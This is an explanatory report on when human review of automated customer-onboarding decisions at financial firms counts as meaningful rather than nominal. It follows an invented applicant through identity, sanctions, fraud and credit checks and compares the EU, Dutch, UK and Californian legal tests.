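# Meaningful and nominal human review of automated decisions when financial firms take on customers

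## How automated onboarding works and where people review it

Onboarding is how a financial firm identifies and checks a new customer, then accepts or refuses them. Anti-money-laundering law requires much of this work. Banks, payment firms and lenders must carry out customer due diligence, which means identifying the customer, verifying their identity and assessing the risk of money laundering. The industry calls this "know your customer", or KYC. Software now does much of it, and each check produces a match, a score, a flag, a summary or a recommendation.

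Many rules call for a person, the reviewer, to examine these outputs. The review is meaningful if the reviewer understands the output, considers the relevant facts, and can and does change the result when it is wrong. It is nominal if it formally exists but has little or no influence on the result. The two can look identical from outside because in both an employee opens a case and clicks a button. The employee's ability to affect the result depends a good deal on what the software has decided before the review.

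*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance [CCAF], 2026) gives a rough idea of how widely AI is used in these checks. Of the financial firms that responded to its survey, 57% were piloting or using AI for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk and underwriting, and 52% for anti-money-laundering and KYC work. Outside fraud detection, most of this use was still at the pilot stage. The firms volunteered and reported their own use, so the figures probably overrepresent keen adopters.

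Lina Haddadi, an invented applicant, is a freelance translator born in 1991. She applies through an online bank's app for a current account with a €1,000 overdraft. Her passport is genuine and nine years old, and she has done nothing wrong, but her name resembles an entry on a sanctions list. The bank, its scores and the sanctions entry are also invented.

### How a score becomes a decision

Most checks produce a score, and the firm chooses a threshold that divides applicants into pass and fail. Many firms instead set two thresholds, so that the software accepts applicants beyond one, refuses those beyond the other, and refers everyone in between to a person.

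Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false clearance lets through someone the firm should have stopped. The opposite error stops an honest applicant. In name screening, this error is called a false match, because the software links the applicant to someone else's record. (In face recognition, "false match" means that an impostor's face passes, which at onboarding is a false clearance. Failing to recognise a genuine person is a "false non-match".) Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better software or better evidence.

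Real matches are also rare, so most alerts can be false. Suppose that 100,000 people apply, one of them is on a sanctions list, and the software flags this person and 2% of everyone else. Reviewers then face about 2,000 alerts, of which one is real. The *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025) describes a review of a small number of fintech firms in which there were often too few staff to handle the alerts, and some staff lacked the skill to analyse them.

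### One application, step by step

Haddadi first photographs her passport. The software reads the printed details, compares them with the machine-readable lines at the foot of the page, checks for signs of tampering, and returns the data with a verdict on authenticity. She continues if the passport clearly passes and is stopped if it clearly fails. If the image is doubtful, she takes a new photograph or her case is referred.

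The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US standards institute NIST apply to government services rather than banks, but they provide a public benchmark for this step: automated document checks may accept at most 10% of forgeries and reject at most 10% of genuine documents. The limit is loose, since a system that only just met it would turn away 100 of every 1,000 honest applicants at the first step. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the figure comes from a US government test of 12 systems, in which accuracy varied with the phone and the state that had issued the document.

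In a later round of the same programme, the Department of Homeland Security tested seven document checkers on identity documents from Maryland and California and on forgeries. *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, an article in the trade outlet Biometric Update, reports that five missed the minimum standard for rejecting forgeries and four missed the one for accepting genuine documents. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries. Applicants who are wrongly rejected face delay or give up. Accepting a forgery also undermines the later checks, because they then screen the name printed on it.

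Haddadi then takes a selfie. The software compares it with her passport picture and returns a similarity score, while a liveness test estimates whether the selfie shows a live person or a photograph, mask or synthetic video. Haddadi passes the liveness test, but her similarity score is 0.78, below the threshold of 0.80, perhaps because the passport picture is nine years old.

For face matching, NIST allows one impostor in 10,000 to pass and one genuine person in 100 to fail, and it requires liveness tests to let through fewer than 7% of attacks. Of 16 commercial face-matching systems that the Department of Homeland Security tested, ten met all its minimum standards, but three failed to recognise more than half of the genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The median system accepted eleven times as many impostors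 when they resembled the victim demographically, so a rate measured on random pairs of faces is a poor guide to the risk from a thief who chooses his victim carefully. In liveness tests, the best of 18 systems let no attack through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. When an automated comparison fails, NIST recommends offering the applicant a comparison by a trained person, and the provider must reassess that person's skill at comparing faces every year.

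The bank then screens Haddadi's name against sanctions lists and against lists of politically exposed persons, meaning holders of prominent public posts, their relatives and their close associates. A true sanctions match bars the firm from serving her. A true match with a politically exposed person only obliges it to look more closely. Spellings vary, so screening software uses approximate or "fuzzy" matching. One common method counts the single-letter changes *d* that turn one name into the other and divides by the length *n* of the longer name:

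similarity = 100 × (1 − *d*/*n*)

Changing "Lina Haddadi" to the listed "Leena Hadadi" takes three single-character edits. Each name has 12 characters, including the space, so the similarity score is 75, which is above the bank's threshold of 70 and triggers an alert. The listed woman was born in 1968 and has a different nationality, but this score is based only on the spelling of the names.

A better threshold would not have helped her. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a staff paper from the US Federal Reserve, tested fuzzy methods on true variants of listed names and on deceptive near misses, and found similar average scores for both. A threshold low enough to catch a listed person's misspelled name will therefore also flag many strangers, and someone has to check those matches. The firm pays for the checks while the applicant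 waits, and it risks a fine if it clears someone who is on the list.

The fraud score draws on circumstantial signals. NIST's list includes a phone number that has recently moved to a new device, a recently created email account, a virtual postal address, the characteristics of the device and earlier fraud reports. The firm passes applicants with low scores, such as Haddadi, refuses those with high scores and sends the rest to an investigator. Someone who has just moved country may have a new number, a new address and a short history, and so look like a fraudster on several counts. But wrongly clearing an applicant can give a criminal an account in a stolen name, and the firm and the victim bear the loss.

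The usual output for money-laundering risk is a rating of low, medium or high, based on such things as occupation, country and expected use of the account. The rating, which is low for Haddadi, mostly determines how much evidence the firm must collect. The *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), which the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority AMLA put out for consultation in February 2026, would have firms match the scope, intensity and frequency of their checks to each customer's risk. An applicant rated too high has to spend more time and supply more documents, and sometimes does not get the account. If the rating is too low, the firm takes on a customer it does not understand, and due diligence failings of various kinds caused 61% of the breaches covered in the EBA's opinion. AMLA also recognises in its draft that refugees, asylum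 seekers and homeless people may have good reasons for lacking standard papers. Software designed for passports and identity cards will tend to reject them at the start.

Because she wants an overdraft, the bank also computes a credit score, an estimate of the probability *p* that she will not repay. If a good loan earns the margin *m* and a bad one loses *L*, lending is profitable on average when *p* is below *m*/(*m* + *L*). With a margin of €100 and a loss of €900, the cut-off is 10%, and a lender may refer applicants who fall close to it. A wrongful refusal costs the lender €100 and leaves the applicant without credit, while a wrongful acceptance costs the lender €900 and can leave the borrower with a debt she cannot repay. The lender sees its bad loans but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The earlier checks have much the same problem, because false clearances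 show up later as losses or fines, but firms mostly have no further data on the honest people they turned away.

Haddadi's credit score is good enough. The bank's decision software combines all the results, finds an open sanctions alert and a failed face match, and recommends refusal.

### Three places for a person

A reviewer may decide referred cases, where the software has stopped without a result. The thresholds determine which applicants are referred, so a forger whose document scores well is never referred.

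A reviewer may also check the software's proposed answer before it takes effect, and confirm or override it. Haddadi's case arrives this way, with "refuse" on the screen. NIST requires this kind of check in one situation, when a provider searches an applicant's face against its whole database. The provider may not turn her down because of a match until a person has confirmed that the match is not someone else, such as her twin. Firms choose which results to hold for checking. If a firm holds only refusals, the check protects applicants but does not catch false clearances.

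The last opportunity for human review comes after a complaint, when the refusal has already taken effect. NIST requires providers to offer redress that applicants can easily find and use, and to assess whether it resolves their problems. Complaints bring in facts that the software never had, such as a name change or a second identity document. But applicants have to know that something went wrong and have the patience to object, and they don't complain when they are wrongly cleared.

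Legally, whether a decision counts as involving a human depends partly on whether the person acted before or after it took effect.

### What language models and agents now do

Until recently, machines mostly produced a number or a flag, and the reviewer gathered the evidence. Language models have begun to take over gathering the evidence too, increasingly as agents, which plan several steps and use tools such as web search. In CCAF's survey, 52% of financial firms were piloting or using agents somewhere in the business. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, urge caution about such claims because the industry has no clear definition of an agent.

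Gathering evidence is the most natural use of LLM agents in onboarding. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that searches the web for bad news about a person, reads the documents it finds and computes a score. They tested it on sanctioned people, people on regulators' watchlists and politically exposed persons, with names from academic sources as clean cases. The agent could tell high-risk from low-risk individuals. But academics have a long and mostly harmless record online, so an ordinary applicant who shares her name with a criminal may be harder to classify.

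Models also sift alerts. In Allen and Hatfield's test, language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. The test used organisations' names and addresses, with artificial variants. It left out personal names because transliterating them raises separate problems, so it does not show how a model would handle "Haddadi". The models were also more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching, which matters for payments but much less for opening an account.

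A model that can rule out a match can propose closing the alert or close it itself. *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), by the sanctions-data supplier OpenSanctions, says that false positives cost little "if a human never has to read them". Automatic closure would have spared Haddadi her alert. But if the model wrongly cleared a listed person, no reviewer would see the mistake unless the firm sampled closed alerts.

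AI agents can also draft the written case for a decision. In a trial at the Swiss bank Incore, they extracted customer data, collected evidence, scored risk and drafted decision records for compliance staff, according to The Paypers' *Kyndryl, Incore Bank, Google Cloud pilot agentic AI KYC*. The companies reported up to 99% accuracy for data extraction, which is the easy part to verify. The consultancy McKinsey, which helps banks install such systems, published less favourable figures in October 2026. Across published evaluations, agents gave consistent answers to the same input in 72% to 100% of runs, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. The Vietnamese news site CafeF, in *McKinsey*, adds that the agents were weaker at judgements such as whether adverse information concerns the right person, which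 is Haddadi's problem.

A reviewer who reads such a summary sees evidence that a model has selected and reworded. If the search confuses the customer with someone else, that error can reappear in the summary and the recommendation, and look like three separate reasons for refusal. This makes it important how much of the original material the case file includes.

### Who supervises the process

Anti-money-laundering supervisors check whether firms know their customers and screen them properly. They worry mainly about false clearances, but they also watch for "de-risking", where firms refuse whole groups of customers as too risky or too costly to check. Four-fifths of the authorities that the EBA consulted thought unwarranted de-risking was declining or no longer a problem in their country.

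Conduct supervisors, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, look at how firms treat customers and handle complaints, so wrongful refusals concern them. Data protection authorities check whether the firm used accurate personal data and whether a person took a real part in the decision. AI authorities are the newest supervisors, though for banks the EU's AI Act normally leaves enforcement to the national financial supervisor. The Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts fraud detection. Prudential supervisors, who check that banks are sound, also have an interest. Britain's made AI adoption one of its priorities for 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

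One refusal can therefore concern several authorities. If the bank turns Haddadi down, an anti-money-laundering supervisor will want to know how it resolved the sanctions alert, and a conduct supervisor will want to know whether it gave her a fair hearing when she complained. A data protection authority will ask what the reviewer did between opening the case and confirming the refusal. The AI Act's rules on credit scoring would have little relevance, because her credit score was fine.

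## When a decision legally counts as having a human in it

Suppose the bank's reviewer opens Lina Haddadi's file, sees the recommendation to refuse, and confirms it eleven seconds later. Under data protection law, if the reviewer took a real part in the refusal, an employee made the decision with help from software. Otherwise, the decision was "solely automated". In the EU the bank then needs a special legal ground for it, and Haddadi can usually demand that a person review the decision.

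A human reviewer can keep a decision out of the "solely automated" category by taking part before it is made, or can provide a remedy afterwards for someone whom software has refused. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes these two roles. Firms sometimes confuse them, but offering an appeal to a person does not mean that a person made the original decision.

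### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) said the article applies only when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree. The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can breach it even if no applicant objects.

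The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that significantly affects a person, so automatically refusing Haddadi an overdraft would qualify. The preamble does not mention current accounts, but being refused one presumably affects a person just as much if they need it to receive wages or pay rent. A request for a better photograph of her passport would almost certainly not qualify.

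The prohibition has three exceptions. A firm may take a solely automated decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

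The "necessary" test is hard to meet because a bank can nearly always employ someone to decide. But the European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 accept that a very large number of applications may make automation necessary, at least for a first sift. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. Automated decisions may rest on such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law. So a bank that automatically refuses people whose selfies don't match their passports probably cannot rely on the contract exception alone.

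The GDPR does not define "solely" in Article 22. The guidelines on the article rule out a literal reading, under which a single click by an employee would take a decision outside it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines as saying that a firm cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a machine output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines also state that firms should record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when they assess a system's privacy risks.

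Guidelines are not legislation, and researchers quoted by the Dutch authority found few court decisions on what "meaningful" means. A firm has much to gain from a generous reading, because Article 22 no longer applies once a review counts as meaningful. The applicant then loses the right to human intervention and, quite possibly, the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR guarantees at least for solely automated decisions. General duties of accuracy, fairness and transparency still apply, but a bank that passes off a nominal review as meaningful avoids the prohibition and makes it harder for the applicant to discover what happened.

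Many organisations call their systems "decision support" rather than automated decision-making, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority. The assessment cites Bank of England figures from 2024, in which 55% of financial firms' AI applications involved automated decisions but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The legal status of the rest depends largely on what employees do with the output.

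### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. After it gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

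If that argument had succeeded, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would have owed her none because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained a score it had bought. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court considered that treating the score as mere preparation would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

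A human signature at the lender may therefore not be enough. In a letter to the Dutch parliament, the government read the judgment as covering cases where a person takes the final decision but the outcome depends mainly on the score. But the Court took its facts from the German court (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and it didn't set a percentage of decisions that must follow the score for the judgment to apply. If a bank's staff refused 60 of every 100 low scorers and accepted the other 40 after reading their payslips, it would be hard to say that the score determined the outcome. If they refused 99, it probably would. Even a refusal rate of 99% would not be conclusive, since careful reviewers would also agree with a very accurate score nearly every time.

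The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) that the judgment extends Article 22 to service providers that never deal with the loan itself. If Haddadi's bank buys its fraud score from an outside firm and refuses nearly everyone above a certain value, the supplier is taking a decision about her and needs one of the three exceptions. The supplier has no contract with her, but it might be able to rely on the bank's, because the GDPR refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning an organisation that determines why and how to use personal data. It would still have to show that an automated score was necessary, and it would owe her an explanation and a way to contest the score.

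The supplier's position also depends on how its clients use the score, which it does not control. The same score can count as a decision at a bank that always follows it, but as a piece of evidence at a bank that often doesn't. A careful supplier would want its contracts to limit how clients use the score, and to know how often their reviewers depart from it.

SCHUFA was a controller in its own right, but many identity-checking firms process passports and selfies only on a bank's instructions. The bank is then responsible for both the score and the refusal. The Court's reasoning closed a gap that arises when those responsibilities are split between two companies, so it is not needed here. The main issue is whether the bank's own reviewers did anything meaningful.

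### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have turned the prohibition into a list of permitted cases. It would also have let firms use the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision, removing the main difficulty with "necessary". The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions.

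The member states seem to have had doubts too. In February 2026 they had the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) to consider. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change to Article 22. In April the European Parliament was still working on the data protection part of the package, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 22 keeps its present wording until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

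### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch authority has described meaningful review in more detail than the European guidelines do. It published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, after a public consultation, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the four parts:

- **Human.** Reviewers consider all the relevant factors, including those that the software leaves out, and know enough about AI to do so.
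- **Technology and design.** The screen presents information clearly and in context, and does not encourage reviewers to trust the output too readily.
- **Process.** Review comes at the right time, the workload is manageable, and reviewers have real authority to override.
- **Governance.** The organisation documents its policy, trains its reviewers and monitors the results, including the override rate.

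The guidance offers questions and examples but sets no fixed threshold. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation draft of March 2025 gives the example of someone who leaves an address field empty because their home address is protected. Software may draw the wrong conclusion from the empty field, while a person could find out the reason. According to the draft, a decision may still be solely automated if reviewers cannot take such circumstances into account.

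The authority soon applied the guidance to the Dutch tax administration, which uses software to select returns for checking. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to an August 2025 letter, human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment determines the consequences instead of the computer's. The employee needs access to all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned can add. The employee must also be competent to take the decision, understand in outline how the software reached its result, and be able to go against the output, doing so when necessary. Time pressure or a confusing system can be enough to make the decision solely automated.

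The tax administration had more than 100 selection tools and reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them. The authority told it to examine whether that intervention was also meaningful, and whether the remaining tools produced automated decisions with significant effects. A supervisor could ask the same of a bank that reports a "human in the loop" for each of its onboarding checks.

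The guidance does not settle when an outcome is a "decision" under Article 22 or when it affects someone significantly, according to the accompanying press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

### Britain permits what the EU prohibits

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This turns the European guidelines' requirement for meaningful oversight into a statutory test. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

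The consequences of failing the test are now milder. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that it does not apply retroactively. A British bank may refuse Haddadi's overdraft automatically, but under Article 22C it must then give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

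Article 22B keeps part of the prohibition. A significant decision based even partly on sensitive data may be solely automated only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for it and there is also a substantial public interest. This makes the failed selfie relevant again, much as in the EU. A firm also may not make a solely automated significant decision if it processes the data under "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis that covers purposes such as preventing crime. A bank that chose this basis for its fraud checks would need a meaningful human review before refusing anyone because of them.

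In principle, the new regime gives firms less reason to pretend that a human makes the decision, since a bank can admit that software does. But the safeguards cost money, and a firm that classifies its system as decision support still avoids them.

The ICO published its draft interpretation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Its criteria for meaningful involvement are when the person steps in, whether they can change the outcome, what training they have and whether they consider the relevant factors. Involvement must be active and not tokenistic, according to *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The ICO defines "decision" broadly, but systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type, fall outside the provisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft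 automated decision-making guidance*. A bank might argue that "refuse anyone under 18" is such a rule. The argument is much weaker for "refuse anyone whose fraud score exceeds 900", because a person chose the threshold but a model produced the score.

The consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The guidance was still a draft in June, and no final version seems to have followed. It is meant to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO has yet to develop. Regulations made in 2026 require the code, according to the website Shadow AI Watch. Article 22D also allows the Secretary of State to declare by regulation that a particular kind of review does or does not count as meaningful, so a future minister could settle the status of batch approval, for example, without waiting for a court.

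The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account. It is therefore less certain in the UK that a supplier's score can itself be the decision, but the duty to consider the role of profiling supports that reading.

### California's definition and its gap

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board voted unanimously on 24 July 2025 to adopt rules on automated decision-making technology, according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* (2025). Businesses already using this technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

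Under the rules, a decision has human involvement only if a person knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the technology legally counts as having replaced human decision-making, and the consumer has rights to notice, to an explanation and, with exceptions, to opt out.

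California's rules will in practice miss most onboarding decisions, even though they count decisions to provide or deny loans and deposit accounts as significant. The state's privacy act does not apply to personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and it also exempts much of the data in credit reports. The federal law protects people who seek financial products for personal, family or household purposes, so it would normally cover an application for a personal account with an overdraft. California's rules might be more likely to protect Haddadi if she applied for an account for her translation business. For banks, California's definition is mainly useful as a clear statement of what a reviewer has to do.

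### The tests compared

| | EU: Article 22 and guidelines | Dutch guidance | UK: Articles 22A–22D and ICO draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions | Prohibited, with three exceptions | As in the EU | Permitted with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Permitted with notice, explanation and usually an opt-out |
| Reviewer's knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Competence, plus an outline grasp of the software | Training | Ability to interpret and use the output |
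| Material to consider | All relevant data | All relevant data, including what the applicant can add | Relevant factors | The output and other relevant information |
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Ability to go against the output, and use of it when necessary | Power to alter the outcome | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Timing | Before the decision | Before any significant consequence | In the taking of the decision | Before the decision |
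| Influence | Routine approval without influence does not count | The person's assessment determines the consequences | Active involvement; the role of profiling counts | The person must analyse the output |

The tests mostly agree on what a reviewer needs, but they differ more on whether the power to change the result is enough. California requires knowledge, authority and an actual analysis, so a reviewer who reads each file properly and always ends up agreeing with the software should pass. The Dutch authority considers who determines the consequences, and would at least want to look into a long run of agreement. The SCHUFA judgment goes further and treats a bought-in score as a decision if it determines the result in almost all cases, whatever the lender's staff were able to do.

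None of the four tests contains a number, such as a minimum override rate. The Dutch consultation draft explicitly leaves the ideal time per case open because it depends on the context. The GDPR still requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A bank is therefore in a weak position if it cannot show what its reviewers looked at, or that they ever changed anything, even if every one of them was conscientious.

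### Four hard cases

Many firms let software accept applicants and send only the proposed refusals to a person. This can work well for the refusals. In advice on the tax administration's tools, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that software may select cases by risk, without a specific law allowing it, if a meaningful review then determines whether consequences follow. The selection itself must not have other significant effects, which it might if a bank kept a "high risk" flag on the applicant or shared it with other firms.

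The acceptances remain solely automated. They have legal effects because they create contracts, but the contract exception will often cover them, and few people complain about being accepted. Partial acceptances are more awkward. If the software gives Haddadi the account without the overdraft, the bank's system may record this as an acceptance, so no reviewer will see it. But she has been refused credit automatically, which the GDPR gives as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers.

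Batch approval is easier to judge. A reviewer who selects 40 proposed refusals and confirms them with one click has not considered anyone's data, so the refusals are solely automated under all four tests, even if the reviewer had the authority to overturn each one. Confirming refusals one at a time helps only if the reviewer has enough time to consider each case. A reviewer who handles 500 cases in a seven-hour day has about 50 seconds for each, which may be enough to compare two birth dates but not to read a set of bank statements.

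Closing alerts in a batch can be defensible when the reviewer has checked the fact that decides every case. Suppose one sanctions entry for a man born in 1931 has triggered 40 alerts on applicants in their twenties. A reviewer could check the entry, confirm that all 40 birth dates rule out a match, and close the alerts together. Batching would be much harder to defend for refusals based on a general risk score, because the applicants may have nothing in common except the score.

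Suppose the bank accepts Haddadi, screens her name again two weeks later and blocks her account at once. A reviewer clears her after four days, during which she cannot pay her rent. Even an excellent review concerns only whether the block should continue. Software made the original decision to block the account, and in the Dutch authority's view significant consequences may begin only after meaningful intervention. A bank might reply that money can leave an account in seconds, and that sanctions law does not let it wait for an employee. Those are reasons to use the exception for decisions authorised by law, with the safeguards it requires, but the original decision would still have no human in it.

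Whether a block on an account is a significant decision depends largely on how long it lasts and whom it affects. A ten-minute hold on an empty account would rarely matter. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft gives freezing a bank account as an example of a decision that is significant for some people but not others, and it encourages firms to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart. A bank usually cannot know which new customers need their money immediately, for example to pay rent.

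Finally, a bank may let software make every decision and provide a person only on appeal. The original refusal then counts as solely automated everywhere. In Britain this is generally lawful if the bank offers the Article 22C safeguards and does not rely on sensitive data. California lets a business withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. In the EU the decision must first fall under an exception in Article 22, and offering an appeal does not create one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens rejected the idea that profiling is acceptable so long as a person intervenes after the decision, saying it was incompatible with the text of Article 22.

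The Dutch authority applies the same standard of meaningfulness to human intervention before and after a decision, so the person who hears an appeal must actually reconsider the case. Britain's parallel rules for the police, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), require anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in reconsidering a decision to also consider how far profiling produced the new conclusion. If the bank's appeals clerk only runs Haddadi's name through the same screening software and reports the same similarity score of 75, Haddadi has received a second automated decision.

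## What financial rules require of human review at onboarding

Data protection law applies to every industry, but financial law is more specific about onboarding. From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will allow software to decide who becomes a customer only if there is meaningful human intervention. Other rules call for a trained person to carry out a single step, such as comparing a face with a passport, or for people to supervise the software without seeing each application. The United States has no general duty of human review.

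### Article 76(5), clause by clause

The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on preventing money laundering and terrorist financing applies directly in every member state. Under Article 76(5), banks and other covered firms "may adopt decisions resulting from automated processes", including profiling and AI systems, if they meet three conditions.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 76(5) does not contain the word "solely". A bank can avoid the Article 22 prohibition by having a person take a real part in the decision, but Article 76(5) requires that participation for the decision to be lawful. A bank therefore gains nothing by calling its software "decision support".

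One condition is that the software may process only data that the firm obtained under Chapter III of the Regulation, which covers customer due diligence. Haddadi's passport details, the planned use of her account and the results of sanctions screening all fall under that chapter. It is less clear whether the signals behind her fraud score do, such as a phone number that recently moved to a new device, because banks collect many of them to stop theft rather than to know the customer. A bank that uses all this data in one onboarding model may have to separate the fraud signals from the due diligence data.

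Banks may also be unable to use warnings from other banks in automated decisions. The Regulation lets firms form partnerships to share information about risky customers, but the rules on these partnerships are in Chapter VI. A literal reading therefore keeps shared information out of automated decisions. A bank could reply that the partnerships exist partly to help with duties under Chapter III. Even then, the bank must make its own assessment of the information before refusing anyone because of it. Partners may share AI-generated information only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight.

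The central condition covers any decision to enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or decrease the extent of due diligence. Each of these requires "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". Accuracy presumably concerns the facts, such as whether Haddadi is the woman on the sanctions list. Appropriateness is broader, since a bank could have all its facts right about a refugee without a passport and still be wrong to refuse her when other papers would do.

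The condition covers acceptances as well as refusals, so having people check only the proposed refusals would not be enough. Acceptances matter in a money-laundering law because every customer who is wrongly cleared is accepted. A person must also intervene if the software rates Haddadi as low-risk and the bank therefore asks her for less evidence, because that decreases the extent of due diligence.

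The person who decides must also work for the firm. Article 18 of the Regulation bars firms from outsourcing the decision to enter into a business relationship or the decision on a customer's risk profile. A bank may still pay an outside company to compare faces or investigate alerts, but that company's employees cannot make the final decision.

Finally, the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. "Customer" must include people whom the firm has turned away, because the same paragraph refers to refusing to enter into a relationship "with a customer". There is an exception for reports of suspicious activity to the authorities, and Article 73 forbids a firm to reveal that it has made such a report or is analysing someone for money laundering. If the bank refuses Haddadi because it could not rule out a sanctions match, and makes no report, the exception does not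 obviously apply. A cautious compliance department might invoke it anyway, and Haddadi would then not learn that her date of birth could have settled whether she was the person on the sanctions list.

Article 76 also lets firms process sensitive data where strictly necessary to prevent money laundering. They must inform applicants, use accurate and reliable sources, and avoid discriminatory outcomes. The article may give banks a firmer legal basis for automated face checks than the GDPR's contract exception, but they would still need to provide human intervention.

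It is less clear whether Article 76(5) covers refusals of credit. The published text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), defines a business relationship as a commercial relationship with some repetition or duration. If Haddadi gets the account without the overdraft, the bank has entered into a relationship with her, so the refused overdraft is mainly a matter for the GDPR. But a lender that offers only loans refuses the whole relationship when it refuses the loan. A literal reading would then require human intervention in every automated credit refusal and, because of the limit on data, would keep most credit data out of the software. It seems unlikely that legislators meant to abolish automated credit scoring in an article on money-laundering data, especially since the EU's AI Act regulates such scoring in detail. The narrower reading, which confines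 Article 76(5) to decisions based on due diligence, is more plausible.

### A person for every application, or a person over the rules?

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year and its software finds nothing wrong with 90,000 of them. On a strict reading of Article 76(5), a person must take a real part in each of those acceptances. On a looser reading, people would only need to approve the rules and thresholds, decide the unclear cases, and check a sample of the rest.

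The looser reading has some support. Under the Regulation, a decision must be "subject to" human intervention, which is a weaker requirement than that a person take it. Anti-money-laundering law generally requires firms to concentrate their effort where the risk is highest, and 90,000 hurried checks of unremarkable people would be a poor use of compliance staff. "Human intervention" is also the GDPR's term for something that an applicant can request after an automated decision, and the legislators may only have meant to carry that safeguard over.

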